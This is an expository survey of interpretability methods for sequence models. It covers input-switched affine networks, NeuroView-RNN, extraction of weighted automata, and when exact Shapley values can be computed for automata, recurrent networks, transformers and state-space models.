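Foerster, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *Input Switched Affine Networks*, describe a recurrent network that reads symbols from a fixed set, such as the letters of the alphabet. Each symbol x has its own matrix W(x) and its own vector b(x), and the network updates its hidden state by

hₜ = W(xₜ) hₜ₋₁ + b(xₜ)

Suppose the hidden state is a single number that starts at 0, and the network knows two letters, with W(a) = 0.5, b(a) = 1, W(b) = 1 and b(b) = −1. Reading a, b, a produces the states 1, 0 and 1. Each letter adds its own b, and every later letter multiplies that amount by its W:

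- The first a adds 1, which the b leaves unchanged and the last a halves, so it contributes 0.5.
- The b adds −1, which the last a halves, so it contributes −0.5.
- The last a contributes 1.

The contributions add up to the final state, which is 1. A linear output layer turns the state into one logit for each possible next symbol, so every logit is also an exact sum of contributions. This does not hold for the probabilities, because they are a nonlinear function of the logits.

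Foerster and colleagues trained such a network to predict the next character of Wikipedia text. After "annual reve", the letters "reve" alone favour an "r", as in "reverse", but the contributions from "annual" change the prediction to "n", as in "revenue". A character's contribution shrank quickly over the first ten or so characters after it, then more slowly. Using more than about ten characters of history barely improved the predictions.

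They also worked out the complete algorithm of a network with 35 hidden units that counts how deeply two kinds of brackets are nested, up to five levels. The network has to report each count one step late. In a suitable coordinate system, only 24 dimensions matter, twelve for the current counts and twelve for the previous counts, which the network outputs. An opening bracket moves a marker one place along a list, and a closing bracket moves it back. This is a stronger result than finding a cell that tracks the nesting level, because the matrices determine what happens for every possible input.

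### An exact sum is not the only one

The last a in the example adds 1 and halves everything before it. The network's sum assigns the effect of the halving entirely to the earlier letters, whereas Shapley values split it equally between each earlier letter and the last a. If removing a letter means skipping it, the Shapley values for a, b, a are 0.75, −0.75 and 1, which also add up to 1.

A letter's contribution therefore doesn't always equal the change in the final state when that letter is removed. For the sequence a, a, the final state is 1.5 and the last letter contributes 1, but removing that letter lowers the state by only 0.5, to 1.

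Two networks with identical outputs can also have different contributions. In the example, we can add 1 to every hidden state, including the starting state, and subtract it again in the output layer. This changes b(a) to 1.5 and leaves the other three values unchanged. The output stays the same for every possible sequence, but the letters in a, b, a now contribute 0.75, −0.5 and 1.5. The starting state contributes 0.25 and the output layer −1. Foerster and colleagues point out that Murdoch and Szlam's exact decomposition for LSTMs, designed at about the same time, is not unique. The example shows that their own decomposition isn't unique either. Shapley values avoid this problem because they depend only on the model's outputs once the replacement values are fixed.

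### What the linear design costs

The table compares the network with LSTMs by the average number of bits needed to encode the next symbol, where lower is better.

| Text and maximum size | LSTM | Input-switched affine network |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, 80,000 weights | 1.85 | 1.92 |
| Wikipedia, 320,000 weights | 1.68 | 1.71 |
| Wikipedia, 1.28 million weights | 1.59 | 1.58 |
| Wikipedia in pairs of characters, 1.3 million weights | 3.4 | 3.55 |
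| Billion Word Benchmark, 41 to 44 million weights | 1.1 | 1.36 |

The readable network matches the LSTM only on Wikipedia characters at the largest size. A linear network that uses the same matrix for every symbol needs 3.1 bits per character at any size, so most of the readable network's ability comes from having a separate matrix for each symbol.

Using a separate matrix for each input symbol is also the network's main limitation. Wikipedia text in this format has 27 characters, so the best network, with 216 hidden units, had 27 matrices. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, matrices of the same size would need 2.3 billion weights. The network also can't take voltages as input unless someone first rounds them to a fixed set of levels. Foerster and colleagues leave continuous inputs to future work.

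### Does a weight on a hidden state explain an input?

Barberan, Alemohammad and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroView-RNN*, keep the nonlinear recurrent network and change only its output. An ordinary recurrent classifier uses the last hidden state or an average of all of them. NeuroView-RNN feeds the hidden states of all T steps to one linear classifier, with separate weights v for each step and class:

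score of class c = Σ v(c, t) · ReLU(hₜ), summed over t = 1 to T

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The score is an exact sum with one term per time step, and Barberan and colleagues interpret the weights as the importance of each step.

However, the terms belong to hidden states, and a hidden state can contain information from any earlier input. Suppose a network copies the first input into every hidden state, so that h₁ = h₂ = h₃ = x₁. A classifier with all its weight on h₃ seems to depend on the third step but uses only the first input. Spreading the weight evenly over the three states would give the same output.

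Computing a contribution also requires multiplying the weight by the hidden state, which varies with the input. Barberan and colleagues mostly plot the average weight over all hidden units at a step, which can be zero when large positive and negative weights cancel.

Their own experiments show that the weights can be unstable. On recordings of insect wingbeats, two ways of setting the initial recurrent weights led to similar patterns of importance, but a third emphasised different steps. In another test, they removed the steps with the highest weights from a two-class dataset with 24 steps. Accuracy fell from 96.4% to 72.7% with one step removed and to 43.9% with five, then rose to 89.5% with ten. They attribute the recovery to each class having only about five steps with high positive weights, so removing more also removed steps that counted against the class.

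The weights are even harder to interpret for text because they belong to word positions, which have no fixed meaning. Barberan and colleagues found that the words at the ten most heavily weighted positions included pronouns and prepositions as well as fitting words such as "unpleasant" and "perfect".

The design often improves accuracy. On 20 public time-series datasets, the best NeuroView network beat the best ordinary one on 14, tied on three and lost on three. Some gains were large, such as from 50% to 75% on one dataset. For each design, these figures use the best of three network sizes. On film reviews, which had to be cut or padded to 1,000 words, accuracy fell by about two percentage points.

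### Hidden Markov models beside an LSTM

A hidden Markov model is always in one of a few hidden states. One table gives the probability of moving from each state to every other, and another gives the probability of each observation in each state. With ten states, a person can study both tables or colour a text by state.

Krakovna and Doshi-Velez fitted a hidden Markov model to their data and passed its state probabilities to the output layer of a small LSTM. The hidden Markov model makes part of the prediction, and the LSTM fills in the rest. Because the hidden Markov model has no access to the LSTM's states, it doesn't describe the LSTM. In Linux code, the two models learned partly different features of spaces and comments.

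On Linux code, a hidden Markov model with 20 states had an average log-likelihood of −2.55 (closer to zero is better), and an LSTM with 10 cells had −2.17. The combination scored −2.07, but an LSTM with 20 cells did better, at −1.88.

The result was different for heartbeat detection, where the readable hidden Markov model did nearly as well alone, so there was little reason to add an LSTM. The hidden Markov model, the LSTM and the combination all scored −0.54 when detecting heartbeats in new patients from six continuous signals. For a single patient, the hidden Markov model scored −0.34 and the best of the others −0.33.

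### Testing one cell like a circuit

Engineers often characterise an unknown device by feeding it simple signals. In *Response Characterization for Auditing Cell Dynamics in Long Short-term Memory Networks*, Hasani, Amini and colleagues (2018) do the same with single LSTM cells. They isolate a cell with its trained weights and feed it a step, which jumps from 0 to 1 halfway through, and a sine wave. They measure how far the output moves, how long it takes to settle, how strongly it follows the wave and whether it rises or falls with it. The method doesn't require anyone to recognise a pattern in the data, so it suits signals that people can't read by eye.

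In a network that read handwritten digits pixel by pixel, cells that settled quickly in isolation also reacted sooner to a real digit. Hasani and colleagues tested whether the measurements predict a cell's importance by switching off the cells of four 128-cell networks one at a time. For digits and carbon dioxide levels, cells with stronger responses generally mattered more.

In a network that predicted protein structure, switching off any one cell had about the same effect as switching off any other. Hasani and colleagues count this as a success because they judged the cells' responses to be similar. But by their own figures, the responses to the step varied almost as much in this network (0.54) as in the one for digits (0.58), where the differences did predict a cell's importance.

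The test also cuts each cell off from the other 127, whose outputs are normally part of its input. Hasani and colleagues acknowledge that steps and sine waves can't reveal everything an LSTM does.

### Extracting a weighted automaton

A weighted automaton has one matrix A for each symbol, a starting vector α and a final vector β. Its output for a sequence is a product:

f(x₁ … xₙ) = αᵀ A(x₁) A(x₂) … A(xₙ) β

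Adding an entry that always equals 1 to the hidden state of an input-switched affine network turns the network into a set of weighted automata, one for each logit.

Okudono, Waga and colleagues (2019), in *Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks via Regression on State Spaces*, build an automaton that imitates a trained recurrent network:

1. Make a table in which each row is the beginning of a sequence, each column is an ending, and each entry is the network's output for the two joined together.
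2. Extend each beginning by one symbol and check whether its new row is approximately a weighted sum of the existing rows. If not, add it to the table. The weights in these sums determine the automaton's matrices.
3. Search for a sequence on which the automaton and the network differ by at least a chosen tolerance e. If there is one, use it to extend the table and repeat. Otherwise, accept the automaton.

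The search can't try every sequence, so Okudono and colleagues fit a regression that maps the network's hidden states to the automaton's states. They use it to guide the search towards sequences where the network and the automaton are likely to disagree.

Only some networks can be copied exactly. *Connecting Weighted Automata, Tensor Networks and Recurrent Neural Networks through Spectral Learning* (2020) states that the infinite table of all beginnings and endings must have finite rank, meaning that a finite number of rows can generate all the others. Recurrent networks can compute functions that violate this condition.

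The tolerance is a more useful measure of closeness than log-likelihood, which measures how well a model predicts the data but not whether it agrees with another model. If the outputs of the automaton and the network differed by less than e on every sequence, their Shapley values would differ by less than 2e, because a Shapley value is an average of differences between two outputs of the same model. In practice, the search may miss larger differences, so this bound is not guaranteed.

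The extracted automata closely matched their networks and ran about 1,300 times faster, but Okudono and colleagues had trained these networks to imitate random weighted automata, which makes a close match easier. In a harder test, the network scored strings of balanced brackets, a task no weighted automaton can do at unlimited nesting depth. The extracted automata were accurate up to a certain depth.

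An automaton with 100 states and 27 symbols has 270,000 numbers in its matrices, so automata aren't necessarily easy to read. In *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations under Markovian Distributions*, Marzouk and de la Higuera (2024) observe that researchers assume, without a formal argument, that automata are more transparent than neural networks. The formal argument they offer is that a computer can calculate an automaton's exact Shapley values in a reasonable time.

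### Which models allow exact Shapley values?

Computer scientists usually call a calculation tractable if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. The table combines Marzouk and de la Higuera's result with those in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025). "Hard" means that no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless a widely believed conjecture, such as P ≠ NP, is false. The recurrent networks use ReLU and give a yes-or-no answer.

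| Model and SHAP variant | Independent values | Markov chain | Hidden Markov model | Finite dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted automaton, interventional | Polynomial | Polynomial | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Weighted automaton, conditional | Polynomial | Polynomial | Hard | Hard |
| Recurrent network, interventional | Hard | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| Recurrent network, conditional | Hard | Hard | Hard | No result |

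The columns show which distribution the data come from. In a Markov chain, each value depends only on the one before it. If the replacement values are fixed in advance, the distribution doesn't matter. The calculation then takes polynomial time for weighted automata but is computationally hard for recurrent networks.

Automata are tractable because a computer can add up many subsets at once. Let M(t, k) be the sum of the automaton's state vectors over all ways of keeping k of the first t symbols and replacing the others. If rₜ is the replacement for xₜ, then

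M(t, k) = M(t − 1, k) A(rₜ) + M(t − 1, k − 1) A(xₜ)

The Shapley formula weights each subset only by its size, so the computer can apply the weights at the end. It can score a symbol with two runs, one that always keeps the symbol and one that always replaces it. For a sequence of 5,000 symbols, each run takes about 12.5 million updates, even though there are 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ subsets.

This shortcut works only for linear models, where updating the sum of two states gives the same result as updating each state and then adding the results. ReLU does not have this property, since ReLU(1) + ReLU(−1) = 1 but ReLU(1 − 1) = 0.

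Conditional SHAP is harder because it divides by the probability of the known values. In a Markov chain, what came before a known value is independent of what follows, given that value, so the probability splits into factors and an automaton can include the division in its product. In a hidden Markov model, a known value leaves the hidden state uncertain, so the probability doesn't split this way.

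### Why recurrent networks are hard

The Shapley values of all inputs add up to the model's output minus its average output. Suppose a network's output is always 0 or 1, and is 0 for some sequence. If the Shapley values for that sequence add up to zero, the network's average output is also 0, so it never outputs 1 for a sequence of that length. A fast way to calculate exact Shapley values would therefore also be a fast way to check whether the network outputs 1 for any sequence of a given length.

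Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues show that this question is NP-hard by building networks that encode a known hard problem. Given a list of strings, the problem is to decide whether some string differs from each of them in at most k places. A ReLU network can count the differences as it processes a candidate string and output 1 only if every count is at most k.

For fixed replacement values, the argument uses a voting problem. A recurrent network can add up weighted votes and compare the total with a quota. A voter's Shapley value is above zero exactly when that vote can change some outcome, and deciding whether it can is also hard.

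These worst-case results rule out a fast exact method that works for every recurrent network, but a particular trained network may be easier, and sampling can still give approximate values.

The positive results also require a finite set of symbols. Interventional SHAP is tractable for more kinds of data than conditional SHAP, but it relies on off-manifold inputs. Conditional SHAP is tractable only under simple assumptions about the data, such as that it forms a Markov chain. An electrocardiogram doesn't, because a voltage near zero may come just before a spike or long after one. Marzouk and de la Higuera say that their method extends to data in which each value depends on several earlier values, as long as the number is small.

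The 2025 theorems also cover a global score, the average of an input's signed Shapley values over the data. For the interventional variant, these averages always sum to zero across the inputs, because their sum is the average output minus itself. For a linear model, each average is zero, so a polynomial-time algorithm for this score is of little use there.

### Larger networks, transformers and state-space models

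*SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, Bassan and Katz, 2025) extends the tractable cases to tensor trains, which represent a function as a chain of small arrays. Linear recurrent networks, decision trees and averaged groups of trees can all take this form. With enough parallel processors, the time to compute exact interventional SHAP values grows only with a power of the logarithm of the input's length.

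In binarised networks, all weights and activations are −1 or +1. Exact values are hard to calculate even with one hidden layer, but the calculation takes polynomial time if the width, the number of neurons in a layer, is fixed. The time grows roughly as Rᵂ, where W is the width and R is the number of inputs that must agree before a neuron switches on. With R = 10, Rᵂ is 1,000 for a width of 3 and 10²⁰ for a width of 20. Networks in common use are often hundreds or thousands of neurons wide.

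Without binarisation, exact Shapley values are hard to compute even for a single neuron with a sigmoid output, which maps a weighted sum to a value between 0 and 1. A transformer can simulate such a neuron, so computing exact Shapley values for the probabilities that transformers produce should be hard in general too.

Parts of current models contain exact sums. If the attention weights are held fixed, a transformer's attention head outputs a sum of one vector per token, and Cunningham and Cirone's contribution weights divide up this sum. But the attention weights depend nonlinearly on the text.

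State-space models come closer to the input-switched design. They carry a state from step to step, as recurrent networks do, but update it linearly. In versions such as Mamba, the current input also sets the coefficients of the update. Because the update is still linear in the state, the state of one layer is an exact sum of contributions from that layer's inputs. A complete model stacks many such layers with nonlinear functions between them. From the second layer on, each input mixes many words, so the sums can no longer be traced to single words.
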